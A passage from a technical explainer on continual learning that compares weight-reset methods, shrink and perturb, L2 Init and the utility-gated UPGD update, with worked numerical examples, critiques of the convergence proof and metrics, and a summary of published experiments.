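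With the fix, the three reset methods performed similarly for 19 stages. At the last stage, three of the 20 ReDo runs and two of the continual backpropagation runs diverged, as did one run without resets. In these networks, some weights in the deep attention layers had shrunk exponentially until they were too small to represent as 32-bit numbers. No runs with selective weight reinitialization diverged. A weight that shrinks almost to zero also has a tiny $|gw|$, so the threshold rule tends to resample it in time. Weight resets narrowed the remaining gap, but the network still performed worse than a new one in the last few stages. Shrink and perturb prevented the divergence but not the loss of plasticity.

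Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues applied weight resets to the whole network but applied the unit methods only to the fully connected layers, because nobody had extended those methods to attention layers. Some of the advantage of weight resets may therefore come from covering more of the network rather than from their precision.

### Shrinking every weight and adding noise

Shrink and perturb treats every weight alike, so it needs no measure of utility. Ash and Adams (2019) developed it in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* for networks that receive more data of the same kind. They used Adam to train an 18-layer image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. It reached 74.4% accuracy on unseen images, while a network trained from scratch on the full dataset reached 78.0%. Both networks fitted their training data equally well, so the one trained in two stages had lost some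 of its ability to generalize.

Their remedy, applied whenever new data arrive, is

$$w \leftarrow \lambda w + \text{noise},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is small and random. Shrinking does less damage than one might expect. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, multiplying the weights in all $L$ layers by $\lambda$ multiplies the outputs by $\lambda^L$, which leaves their order unchanged. Suppose a three-layer network gives two classes scores of 4 and 2, or a probability of 88% for the first. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores become 0.5 and 0.25, and the probability falls to 56%. The network makes the same prediction with less confidence.

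Lower confidence also balances the gradients. If the first class is correct, the gradient at its score grows in size from 0.12 to 0.44. Ash and Adams found that without shrinking, new images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones, and that shrink and perturb made the gradients more similar in size. Stronger shrinking tended to improve accuracy but slowed training, while noise often improved accuracy and sped up training.

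In continual learning, researchers usually apply a much weaker version of shrink and perturb at every update. If each update multiplies a weight by $1 - a$ and adds noise with standard deviation $s$, a weight with no gradient eventually becomes a random number with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{2a}$. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues got their best results on the 100-unit digit network without normalization with $a = 0.0001$ and $s^2 = 10^{-7}$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.022. Common initial distributions for a unit with 100 inputs have standard deviations of roughly 0.06 to 0.14. Shrink and perturb therefore resamples weights with no gradient over some 10,000 updates, but from a narrower distribution than the initial one.

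The noise is essential for reviving dead units. Shrinking alone multiplies a dead unit's incoming weights and bias by the same factor, so a negative incoming sum stays negative for the same inputs, even as it approaches zero. This explains how units could keep dying under L2 regularization in Dohare and colleagues' digit experiment even though the weights had stopped growing.

Shrink and perturb works well when old data remain available. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, trained a classifier on 70 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then on all 100. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the classifier learned faster than a new network and ended with higher accuracy. When they combined shrink and perturb with L2 Init, a shorter learning-rate schedule and a better choice of training examples, the classifier matched the new network's accuracy with 2.7 times less computation.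 *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies shrinking and noise when expanding a small trained language model into a larger one. The best values of $\lambda$ were typically between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Pulling weights back to where they started

L2 regularization pulls every weight towards zero, which is rarely where the weight began. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, proposed *L2 Init*, which pulls each weight towards its own starting value $w_0$ by minimizing

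$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_i (w_i - w_{0,i})^2.$$

This is the spring from elastic weight consolidation with two changes. The anchor is the weight's value before any training, and all springs are equally stiff. L2 Init still acts selectively, because the loss resists the pull more for some weights than for others. Suppose a weight started at 0.1, its best value is 2, and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w-2)^2$ with curvature $h$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the weight settles at

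$$w = \frac{2h + 0.01}{h + 0.1}.$$

For a curvature of 1, the weight is 1.83, close to the best value. For a curvature of 0.01 it is 0.27, and a weight that does not affect the loss returns to 0.1. L2 Init therefore resets mainly the weights to which the loss is least sensitive, without computing any utility. It can also revive a dead unit by returning the unit's weights and bias to values at which the unit was active.

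Kumar and colleagues compared L2 Init with other methods on five sequences of image tasks: permuted digits, two problems with randomly labeled images, pairs of ImageNet classes, and a CIFAR-100 problem whose tasks alternate between five new classes and one. With Adam, L2 Init was among the three best methods on every problem and matched or beat continual backpropagation on four. Ordinary L2 regularization prevented the loss of plasticity on permuted digits and the ImageNet pairs but did poorly on the other three problems. Shrink and perturb helped on all five but was consistently less accurate than L2 Init.

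Performance was much worse when Kumar and colleagues drew a new random anchor at every step instead of keeping it fixed. With plain gradient descent, the random anchors would almost average out, leaving a pull towards zero, as in L2 regularization.

L2 Init does not preserve knowledge of earlier tasks. If only an old task needed a weight, the current loss does not counteract the L2 Init penalty, which pulls the weight back toward its initial value. In a small test with 20 pixel permutations, Kumar and colleagues combined L2 Init with elastic weight consolidation, without tuning either method.

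| Method | Average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks (points) | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | 63.4 | 81.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 39.0 | 75.8% |
| Both | 51.1 | 80.0% |

The combination kept most of L2 Init's online accuracy and roughly half of the protection that consolidation added. The two penalties draw each weight towards different values, so some compromise is unavoidable.

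Neither team compared L2 Init with selective weight reinitialization. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, tested L2 Init, shrink and perturb and several unit-reset methods on networks whose training data grew over time. The unit resets did poorly. The paper cites earlier evidence that methods designed to keep a network trainable do little for its accuracy on unseen data, and it is this accuracy that suffers in this setting. Shrink and perturb was competitive on a small vision transformer but not on two convolutional networks, and L2 Init often learned slowly.

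Their own method, FIRE, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with $W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$, the nearest matrix with perpendicular columns of length one. If a layer scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, FIRE sets both factors to 1. It keeps the directions the layer has learned and discards their relative strengths. FIRE outperformed the other methods on the two convolutional networks and beat a carefully tuned shrink and perturb on a small GPT model. But in these tests the networks could train on all the old data, which a streaming learner cannot do.

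### Resets before fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a pretrained network to a new task (*fine-tuning*), but the network may already have lost some plasticity. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) reset weights once, just before fine-tuning. They started with three networks pretrained on ImageNet and reset the 5%, 10% or 25% of weights with the smallest magnitudes. The new values were the mean of the pretrained weights, that mean plus slight noise, or random draws with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 1. The table gives test accuracy without resets and with the best variant, for textures, brain scans and photographs of fruit.

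| Network | Textures | Brain scans | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet (0.5 million parameters) | 57.9% → 60.4% | 96.1% → 95.3% | 82.3% → 82.7% |
| ResNet-50 (25.6 million) | 71.7% → 72.0% | 95.1% → 95.6% | 88.8% → 89.7% |
| ViT-B16 (86.6 million) | 71.6% → 71.8% | 97.7% → 98.0% | 89.9% → 90.7% |

Training time fell substantially for two models. ResNet-50 went from 218 passes through the texture data to 129, and SimpleNet went from 169 passes through the brain scans to 107, but only the ResNet-50 reduction was statistically significant. Most of the accuracy gains are small, and the statistics probably overstate them. Coetzer and colleagues chose the best of 12 variants for each comparison without correcting for this. Their p-value of 0.045 for the vision transformer's gain on textures is also surprisingly low for a difference of less than a fifth of the standard deviation between runs.

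Resetting to the mean worked best here and random draws did harm, the reverse of the result on permuted digits. The scale of the draws probably explains much of this. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and 10% of its weights are replaced, draws with a standard deviation of 0.2 add a random amount of about 2 to its incoming sum, and draws with a standard deviation of 1 add about 10. Draws from a common starting distribution for a unit of this width would add only about 0.45. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues resampled from each layer's own starting distribution, so their new weights were the right size for the layer.

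Resetting to the mean, by contrast, barely changes weights that are already close to zero, so it resembles light pruning. Coetzer and colleagues did not measure dead units or gradients to check whether plasticity had declined before the reset or recovered after it. The gains could therefore come from mild regularization.

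## One update that protects and perturbs

Penalties and gates slow down useful weights, and resets renew useless ones. Combining the two has so far meant running separate mechanisms side by side, as in Kumar and colleagues' test, where two penalties pulled each weight towards different values. Elsayed and Mahmood's UPGD uses one score for both purposes. At every step, it changes each weight by the rule

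$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(g + \xi)(1 - \bar{U}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $g$ is the gradient, and $\xi$ is zero-mean random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The *scaled utility* $\bar{U}$ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor $1 - \bar{U}$ is the *utility gate*. A weight with a scaled utility of 1 would not move, while a weight with a scaled utility of 0 would receive the full gradient and the full noise.

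### The algorithm, line by line

For each new sample, the learner makes its prediction, sees the correct answer and then does the following:

1. It computes the gradient $g$ of every weight. The second-order version also estimates the curvature $h$ with HesScale.
2. It computes each weight's utility, $U = -gw + \tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, or just $-gw$ in the first-order version.
3. It updates the utility trace, $\tilde{U} \leftarrow \beta_u \tilde{U} + (1 - \beta_u)U$.
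4. It divides the trace by $1 - \beta_u^t$ to correct for its start at zero, which gives $\hat{U}$.
5. It finds $\eta$, the largest $\hat{U}$ in the whole network.
6. It divides each $\hat{U}$ by $\eta$ and applies the sigmoid function: $\bar{U} = 1/(1 + e^{-\hat{U}/\eta})$.
7. It draws a separate noise value $\xi$ for every weight.
8. It applies the update rule.

Suppose that at step 10 a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.4 and a curvature of 0.8. Its utility is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If its trace was 0.2 and $\beta_u = 0.9$, the new trace is 0.21, and the correction raises it to 0.322. If the largest utility in the network is 0.645, the ratio is 0.5, the scaled utility is 0.62 and the gate is 0.38. With a noise value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.38, or about 0.0011, compared with 0.003 without the gate.

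The learner needs two passes through the layers, because it can't scale any utility until it has found the largest one. Elsayed and Mahmood's pseudo-code restarts the search for $\eta$ at every layer, which would leave only the maximum of the first layer. This is probably a slip, since their text defines $\eta$ as the maximum over all weights, but implementing it as written could give a weight in a later layer a ratio far above 1, and that weight would hardly move.

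UPGD stores one extra number per weight, the trace, while a streaming consolidation penalty stores two.

### How strongly the gate protects

Elsayed and Mahmood explain the rule using two extreme cases, in which important weights have a scaled utility of 1 and unimportant weights have a scaled utility of 0. Under the published scaling, no weight reaches either value. When $\eta$ is positive, the ratio $\hat{U}/\eta$ is at most 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so even the most useful weight in the network receives 27% of its update. A weight with zero utility has a scaled utility of 0.5 and receives 50%. Only a weight with strongly negative utility receives close to the full update.

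The second column of the table shows the share of the update that each weight receives when the largest utility is 1. The third column shows the shares for the same weights after another weight in the network reaches a utility of 100.

| Utility | Share of update, $\eta = 1$ | Share of update, $\eta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 49.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −1 | 73.1% | 50.2% |
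| −3 | 95.3% | 50.7% |

A single outlier thus pushes almost every gate towards 0.5. UPGD then treats nearly all weights alike, and its update becomes ordinary gradient descent with added noise and half the step size.

The trace reduces the effect of brief outliers. Suppose the weight with the largest utility normally has a utility of 1, and one sample gives it a utility of 1,000. With $\beta_u = 0.9$, its trace jumps to about 101, and the gates stay close to 0.5 for tens of steps. With $\beta_u = 0.999$, the trace only doubles, but the excess takes 693 steps to halve.

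The network's structure creates a more lasting imbalance. When the total first-order utility is positive, conservation of utility gives the average weight in the digit network's last layer about 157 times the utility of the average weight in the first. The maximum $\eta$ is at least as large as the last layer's average, so a first-layer weight of average utility has a ratio of at most 1/157 and receives at least 49.8% of its update. Individual first-layer weights can still have high utility, but the gate protects an average one barely more than a useless weight.

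Even at its strongest, the gate mainly shifts change from some weights to others. In the earlier example of two weights whose sum had to fall by 1.2, both received the same gradient, so without gates each would fall by 0.6. If the first weight has the highest utility and the second has none, their gates are 0.27 and 0.5, and they fall by 0.42 and 0.78. If the second weight is instead harmful, with a gate of 0.95, the first falls by only 0.26. UPGD therefore protects a useful weight best when most of the change can go to a weight with negative utility.

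This makes the choice of utility estimate important. Suppose a network contains the weights of 1.5, 2 and 3 from the earlier one-weight example. All three should be protected, because removing any of them would raise the loss by at least 1.5. They receive 28%, 27% and 32% of their updates with the second-order estimate, and 27%, 50% and 98% with the first-order estimate. The first-order estimate gives the weight of 3 almost no protection from gradients or noise because that weight is moving towards zero.

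A steeper sigmoid would protect useful weights more. If the learner multiplied the ratio by 5 before applying the sigmoid, the most useful weight would receive 0.7% of its update, while a weight with zero utility would still receive 50%. The weak protection therefore comes from how UPGD scales utilities, not from the update rule itself.

The scaling also fails if every utility in the network is negative. Then $\eta$ is negative too, and dividing by it reverses the signs, so the most harmful weight gets the strongest protection. This is rare because a network with hundreds of thousands of weights will almost always have at least one with positive utility.

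### How quickly the gate responds

A change of labels can turn a useful output weight into a harmful one. For example, suppose an output weight of 1 receives an input of 1 and supports the correct class, and the network assigns that class a probability of 0.9. The gradient is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the first-order utility is 0.1. After the labels change, the same weight supports a wrong class, so the gradient becomes 0.9 and the utility falls to −0.9.

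With $\beta_u = 0.9$, the trace falls from 0.1 to zero after one such sample and is negative after two. The gate then rises above 0.5, and the weight changes faster than a useless one. With $\beta_u = 0.9999$, the trace would need about 1,050 such samples to reach zero if the weight did not change in the meantime, so the gate would protect an outdated label assignment for more than a third of a 2,500-step task.

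This may explain why the best $\beta_u$ for UPGD-W in Elsayed and Mahmood's search was 0.9 on label-permuted EMNIST and mini-ImageNet, but 0.9999 on input-permuted digits. However, a fast trace can decay before a class reappears. EMNIST has 47 classes, so a given class appears about once in 47 samples if the classes are equally common. Over 47 steps, a trace with $\beta_u = 0.9$ loses more than 99% of its value, so a weight that matters for only one class has almost no protection by the time that class returns. Only weights that help with many classes keep a high utility.

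### Related update rules

Removing parts of the UPGD rule gives several simpler methods. *Perturbed gradient descent* adds noise to the gradient of every weight and has no gate. Adding weight decay to it gives shrink and perturb, and adding weight decay to UPGD gives *UPGD-W*:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,w - \alpha\,(g + \xi)(1 - \bar{U}).$$

*Non-protecting UPGD* applies the gate to the noise but not to the gradient. This spares useful weights from random changes, but new training can still overwrite them because their gradient updates aren't scaled down. Elsayed and Mahmood included it in their experiments to test whether gating the gradient is necessary to reduce forgetting.

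The table shows how each rule changes a network's most useful weight, which has a gate of 0.27. The weight is 2, the gradient is 1, the noise value is 0.1, and both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.01.

| Method | Change in the weight | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $-\alpha g$ | −0.0100 |
| Perturbed gradient descent | $-\alpha(g + \xi)$ | −0.0110 |
| Shrink and perturb | $-\alpha\lambda w - \alpha(g + \xi)$ | −0.0112 |
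| Non-protecting UPGD | $-\alpha[g + \xi(1 - \bar{U})]$ | −0.0103 |
| UPGD | $-\alpha(g + \xi)(1 - \bar{U})$ | −0.0030 |
| UPGD-W | $-\alpha\lambda w - \alpha(g + \xi)(1 - \bar{U})$ | −0.0032 |

Gating the noise alone makes little difference here because the gradient is ten times as large as the noise. When the gradient is close to zero, non-protecting UPGD and UPGD behave almost identically.

Elsayed and Mahmood also describe a *local* version, which avoids the search for a network-wide maximum. It divides the utility of each weight coming into a unit by the square root of the sum of those weights' squared utilities. A first-layer weight is then no longer compared with weights in the last layer, and an outlier affects only the weights that share its unit. But the squares of these ratios always add up to 1, so most of the ratios must be small when a unit has many inputs. For a unit with 784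 inputs, the typical ratio is 1/28 in size, which corresponds to a gate of 0.491 or 0.509, depending on its sign. At most four of those 784 weights can have a ratio of one half or more. Local scaling also keeps every ratio between −1 and 1, so even the most harmful weight receives no more than 73% of its update.

The *unit-wise* version gives each hidden unit a single utility, estimated with a mask on the unit's output, as in Mozer and Smolensky's skeletonization. The unit's weights share one gate. For the digit network, this requires 450 traces instead of 281,700, not counting biases. The output layer has no hidden units, so it takes ordinary gradient steps with neither a gate nor noise. It can therefore adapt freely when labels change, but its weights are unprotected.

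### Noise and decay in numbers

UPGD-W applies weight decay outside the gate, so it shrinks useful and useless weights at the same rate. On input-permuted digits, its best settings were $\alpha = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. With these settings, decay multiplies every weight by 0.9999 at each step. Over the 5,000 steps of one task, decay alone removes about 39% of each weight, and only the gradient can restore it.

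The gate weakens that gradient too. To hold a weight of 1 steady against this decay, a weight with a gate of 0.5 needs a gradient of 0.02 in size, while the most useful weight, with a gate of 0.27, needs 0.037. If the loss near the best value $w^*$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w - w^*)^2$ and the gate stays at $G$, the weight settles at

$$w = \frac{G h}{G h + \lambda}\,w^*.$$

With a curvature of 1, the weight settles at 98% of its best value for a gate of 0.5 and 96% for a gate of 0.27. With a curvature of 0.01, it settles at 33% and 21%. Under UPGD-W, decay can therefore pull a weight further from its best value when its utility is higher. Placing decay inside the gate would avoid this, because the same factor would multiply both the decay and the gradient.

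The noise is small at each step but accumulates. A weight with zero utility receives noise with a standard deviation of $\alpha\sigma(1 - \bar{U})$ = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If gradients are ignored, decay and noise balance as they do in shrink and perturb, and the weight ends up with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.0005}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.0001}} \approx 0.035.$$

The corresponding figure is 0.019 for the most useful weight and approaches 0.071 for very harmful ones. For a first-layer unit with 784 inputs, common starting distributions have standard deviations between about 0.02 and 0.05, so the noise makes unused first-layer weights roughly as large as newly initialized ones. Deeper in the digit network, units have 150 inputs and start with weights of about 0.05 to 0.12, so the noise produces smaller weights there than reinitialization would.

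On the same problem, shrink and perturb worked best with the same $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ but a step size of 0.001. At that setting, it removes only about 5% of each weight per task, and the spread of its noise settles near 0.022. When both methods use their best settings, UPGD-W erases old values about ten times as fast as shrink and perturb, which makes it harder to attribute a difference between them to the gate.

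On label-permuted EMNIST and mini-ImageNet, the best settings for UPGD-W used no weight decay and noise a hundred times smaller, with $\sigma = 0.001$. A weight with zero utility receives noise of 0.000005 per step, which adds up to a spread of only 0.005 over a million steps without gradients. UPGD-W was therefore almost pure gated gradient descent on these problems, and the noise renewed weights very little.

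### Continuous noise instead of resets

Elsayed and Mahmood describe UPGD as generalizing the generate-and-test methods behind continual backpropagation. The noise generates new features and the utility tests existing ones, but UPGD never discards a weight outright. It needs no replacement rate or maturity threshold, and it can score the weights of any network architecture because computing utility requires only derivatives of the loss.

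The dead unit from the earlier example has an incoming sum of at most −2.5. Its gradients are zero, so its utilities fade to zero, which opens its gates to 0.5 but no further. With the digit settings, and with decay applied to the bias too, the highest possible incoming sum shrinks towards zero while noise accumulates around it. After about 39,000 steps, or nearly eight tasks, the magnitude of that sum has fallen to about 0.05, the typical size of the noise in it. The unit then has a good chance of becoming active for some inputs.

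Decay and noise work much better together than either does alone. Decay alone would keep the sum negative forever. With noise alone, the weight and bias would typically take around 12.5 million steps to wander a distance of 2.5. Continual backpropagation ranks a dead unit last in its layer and could revive this one in a single step after selecting it. UPGD is slower because it gives a dead unit's weights the same noise as any other weights with zero utility.

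Because the noise is gradual, gradients can correct it before it does much damage, as in the earlier example of two redundant weights. But UPGD has no equivalent of setting a newly reset unit's outgoing weights to zero, which keeps the unit from disturbing the next layer. It adds noise to all weights at once, including useful ones. For a unit with 100 inputs of size 1, noise at a gate of 0.5 changes the incoming sum by only about 0.005 in one step, but the accumulated noise has a spread of about 0.35 unless gradients correct it.

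UPGD and continual backpropagation also treat promising new features differently. A weight growing from a small value has positive first-order utility, so UPGD protects it from noise but also slows its growth. Continual backpropagation protects a recently reset unit from another reset until it reaches a maturity threshold, and the gradient trains it at full strength in the meantime.

### What the convergence proof covers

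Elsayed and Mahmood prove that on data from a fixed distribution, UPGD approaches a region where the gradient of the average loss is small. They assume that:

- the gradient never changes faster than a constant $K$ times the distance the weights move;
- the gradients of single samples have a limited variance $\sigma_g^2$ around the average gradient;
- the average squared length of the noise vector is at most $\sigma_n^2$;
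- every scaled utility stays below some number less than 1, so that every gate is at least $\gamma > 0$.

For simplicity, they use the true utility on each sample in place of an estimate or a trace. With $f$ for the average loss, $f_1$ for its starting value, $f^*$ for its lowest possible value and $b$ for the number of samples per update, the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ steps is at most

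$$\frac{2(f_1 - f^*)}{T\alpha(2\gamma - K\alpha)} + \frac{K\alpha\,(\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_g^2/b)}{2\gamma - K\alpha}.$$

The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains, so with a constant step size the proof does not establish that the gradient reaches zero. Elsayed and Mahmood note that exact convergence requires either a growing batch size or a shrinking step size, as it does for other stochastic gradient methods. In this bound, however, a larger batch reduces only the part of the second term due to gradient variance. The part due to UPGD's own noise remains unless the step size or the noise shrinks. A streaming learner has a batch size of 1, and a step size that shrank towards zero would eventually stop it from learning new tasks.

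The bound also holds only if $\alpha$ is below $2\gamma/K$. With the sigmoid scaling, the smallest gate is 0.27, so the limit is about $0.54/K$. For non-protecting UPGD it is $2/K$, because the full gradient is always applied. Stronger protection weakens the guarantee, and full protection removes it. The guarantee is also weak at the settings used for digits. With noise of 0.1 on each of 281,700 weights, $\sigma_n^2$ is about 2,800, and even if $K$ were 1, the noise would add about 53 to the bound on the squared gradient.

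ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness assumption exactly, since their gradients jump when a unit switches on or off. The proof also replaces the average of the gate times the gradient with the product of their averages. This is valid if the gate and the gradient vary independently, but both depend on the same sample.

Gating can bias a weight, as in the earlier example with alternating targets of 1 and 3. The best weight is 2, where the gradients alternate between 1 and −1 and average zero. The true utilities there are 0 for the target of 1 and 4 for the target of 3. If another weight keeps $\eta$ at 4, the gates are 0.5 and 0.27, so the target of 1 moves the weight down by $0.5\alpha$, while the target of 3 moves it up by only $0.27\alpha$. With small steps and no noise, the weight drifts down and settles near 1.74, where the average gradient is not zero. A slow utility trace would largely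 remove this bias by keeping the gate almost constant from sample to sample, so the bias affects the simplified algorithm in the proof more than UPGD with a long trace.

Even a flawless version of the proof would not rule out forgetting, because the average loss $f$ covers only the current data. A network can reach a small gradient on a new task after overwriting everything it learned on the old one. Ordinary gradient descent has a similar guarantee and forgets readily. The proof does not rule out lost plasticity either. If all the units in the last hidden layer are dead and the output biases have settled at their best values, the average gradient is zero, so the network meets the proof's criterion even though it produces the same output for every input.

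## Measuring both failures, and what tests of UPGD found

The convergence proof doesn't show whether UPGD prevents forgetting or loss of plasticity, so the case for the method depends on experiments. Elsayed and Mahmood measured each failure with a separate score, using only the learner's performance on the stream, with no stored samples or separate test set.

### How far one update corrects an error

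The *sample plasticity* score compares the loss on a sample before and after the learner updates on that sample:

$$p = \max\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}},\ 0\right).$$

A tiny constant replaces $L_{\text{before}}$ when that loss is almost zero. If an update raises the probability of the correct class from 20% to 30%, the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20 and the score is 0.25. The score is 1 if the update reduces the loss to zero, and 0 if the loss stays the same or rises.

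Elsayed and Mahmood measure how much plasticity a learner loses over a run by averaging the score over windows twice as long as a task, then subtracting the last window's average from the first's. A fall from 0.30 to 0.22 is a loss of 0.08, and a negative result means the learner became more plastic. In their main comparison, the first window starts at sample 500,000, so the result excludes any plasticity the learner lost in the first half of the stream.

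They prefer this direct score because indirect signs, such as weight size, often don't track plasticity. On input-permuted digits, where lost plasticity should be the only problem, the score correlated strongly with accuracy across methods over the last 100 tasks.

The score can still mislead, because its floor at zero hides how much harm an update does. If one update cuts the loss from 1.6 to 1.2 and another raises it from 1.6 to 2.4, the average score is 0.125, but it would be −0.125 without the floor. The score is also 0.5 for any halving of the loss, whether the probability of the correct class rises from 10% to 32% or from 99.9% to 99.95%.

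The score also depends on step size. For small steps, it is roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient, divided by the loss. With a squared length of 10 and a loss of 1, a step size of 0.001 gives a score of about 0.01, and 0.005 gives about 0.05. A learner that takes larger steps therefore looks more plastic, even if each step makes its predictions on other images worse. Changes in the score within one run are more informative than differences between methods with different step sizes.

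### Whether accuracy rises from task to task

The *online forgetting* score is the learner's accuracy in the first window minus its accuracy in the last. A learner whose accuracy rises from 30% to 60% scores −0.30, and one whose accuracy falls from 30% to 20% scores 0.10. Elsayed and Mahmood define the score as a sum of the changes between successive windows, but the accuracies between the first and last windows cancel. A learner that climbs from 30% to 80% and drops back to 30% therefore scores 0, the same as one that stays at 30%.

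Rising accuracy indicates that the learner is reusing features, if the features stay useful and the tasks are equally hard. Label-permuted problems meet both conditions reasonably well. Reusing features does not help on input-permuted digits, so a positive score there reflects lost plasticity instead.

The score favours methods that start with low accuracy. A method that climbs from 20% to 60% scores −0.40, while one that climbs from 50% to 70% scores only −0.20, even though the second is more accurate in both windows. The score therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

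More importantly, the score does not measure whether a network can still do its old tasks. Such a test would not make sense with permuted labels, because a network that gives the correct label for the current task will usually be wrong on earlier tasks unless it also receives information about which permutation applies.

Other researchers measure forgetting by retesting a network on held-out data from earlier tasks. In *From Generic to Dedicated*, Wu, Wang and Lin (2026) record a network's accuracy on each task's test images right after it learns the task, and then how far that accuracy falls as training continues. A fall from 80% to 50% counts as 30 percentage points of forgetting. They used these measures on CIFAR-100 to compare two ways of averaging weights during training. Computing gradients at the latest weights made the network learn new tasks better but forget more than computing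 them at the averaged weights.

Bonnet and colleagues' test on 200 pixel permutations also used held-out images from earlier tasks. This is possible because the pixel arrangement identifies each image's task. UPGD could be tested the same way on input-permuted digits, but Elsayed and Mahmood scored it only on the current permutation.

Accuracy on the current task can also hide differences in plasticity. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) found that several methods had nearly identical average accuracy on the current task but differed clearly when adapting to future tasks from a few examples. EWC adapted well in a short sequence of five digit tasks but much less well in longer sequences, while plain SGD remained competitive. Online accuracy probably has less of this problem because it counts the mistakes a learner makes while still adapting.

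The length of the sequence also matters. After each task in label-permuted EMNIST, Elsayed and Mahmood measured accuracy on 250 held-out images labelled according to the current permutation. SGD's accuracy fell over the first few tasks, as in most studies of forgetting, but then recovered and held steady, which a test of only five tasks would have missed.

### Four streams of a million samples

Elsayed and Mahmood compared ten methods on their four image problems. Besides UPGD-W and its non-protecting version, they ran SGD and Adam with weight decay, perturbed gradient descent, shrink and perturb, and the streaming versions of EWC, SI, MAS and RWalk. For each method and problem, they searched up to 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest online accuracy over the whole stream.

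| Problem | Tasks | Runs | UPGD-W | Streaming EWC | Shrink and perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-permuted MNIST | 200 of 5,000 steps | 20 | Level | Kept falling | Level |
| Label-permuted CIFAR-10 | 400 of 2,500 steps | 10 | Kept rising | Kept rising | Lower |
| Label-permuted EMNIST | 400 of 2,500 steps | 20 | Kept rising | Kept rising | Lower |
| Label-permuted mini-ImageNet | 400 of 2,500 steps | 20 | Kept rising | Kept rising, among the best | Level, but lower |

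On input-permuted MNIST, methods designed only to reduce forgetting kept losing accuracy. UPGD-W did not, but neither did shrink and perturb, which doesn't protect useful weights. Streaming RWalk declined even though the original RWalk was meant to address both forgetting and loss of plasticity. In a separate run of 15 million steps, with a new permutation every 60,000 steps, UPGD-W kept its plasticity through all 250 tasks, unlike Adam.

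The **label-permuted CIFAR-10** test used a small convolutional network. All methods improved over time, and most lost no plasticity as measured by the sample score, so forgetting was the main difficulty. Methods without a mechanism against forgetting, such as Adam with weight decay, peaked slightly above 40% accuracy, while the methods that protect weights kept improving.

On **label-permuted EMNIST**, which used the same network as the digit task, most methods lost plasticity. UPGD-W, streaming EWC and streaming MAS kept improving and overtook the methods that address only lost plasticity, but streaming SI and streaming RWalk did not. Elsayed and Mahmood attribute RWalk's difficulties to the added loss of plasticity, since it had no such difficulty on CIFAR-10.

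For **label-permuted mini-ImageNet**, the learner trained a two-layer network on top of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The methods that address forgetting, including streaming EWC, again did best, while the shrink-and-perturb method held steady at a lower level. Because mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, the frozen network already had features suited to these images. The experiment therefore tests protection only in the two trainable layers.

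Streaming EWC did about as well as UPGD-W on the three label-permuted problems. UPGD-W stood out because it did well on those problems and also avoided the decline on input-permuted digits. Its forgetting and plasticity scores were among the best overall. But Elsayed and Mahmood tuned it separately for each problem, so they did not show that one setting can handle both kinds of change.

Rising accuracy also does not necessarily mean that a network is getting better at recognizing new images. Mini-ImageNet has 60,000 images, so a stream of a million samples shows each one about 17 times on average, usually with a different label each time. A network could improve partly by learning features specific to those images. Testing on held-out images, as in the EMNIST check, would measure how much of the improvement carries over to new ones.

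### Two small regression problems

Elsayed and Mahmood also tested UPGD on a task simple enough to isolate each failure. The network received 16 random inputs and had to output the average of two of them. It had hidden layers of 300 and 150 units with no activation function, so it could compute only linear functions and had no units that could die. The task changed every 200 steps.

In one version, the target moved to the next pair of inputs with each task. SGD's error grew as the pairs changed. The weights leaving the last hidden layer had shrunk, which made it harder to change the weights further back. Perturbed gradient descent and non-protecting UPGD did better than shrink and perturb, so weight decay hurt performance here. UPGD improved rapidly over successive tasks and did best.

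Elsayed and Mahmood intended this version to test plasticity alone, but 16 inputs make only eight such pairs, so the same pairs must recur. A learner that retains something from a pair's last appearance has an advantage. Noise is unlikely to explain UPGD's lead, because UPGD's best noise level was only 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for perturbed gradient descent.

In the other version, the pair stayed the same and the target's sign flipped, so a learner could keep all its features and reverse only the output weights. SGD again got worse over time. Shrink and perturb, perturbed gradient descent and non-protecting UPGD held steady, while UPGD kept improving. Since non-protecting UPGD gates only the noise, this suggests that UPGD's improvement comes from also gating the gradient.

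The second-order utility gave better results than the first-order one in both versions. The main image experiments used the first-order utility, so they may understate what UPGD could achieve with better utility estimates, although curvature is much easier to estimate in a linear network.

### Adding and removing the parts

To separate the effects of weight decay, noise and the utility gate, Elsayed and Mahmood first added them to SGD one at a time, then removed one at a time from the full UPGD-W. They averaged each variant's results over 10 runs.

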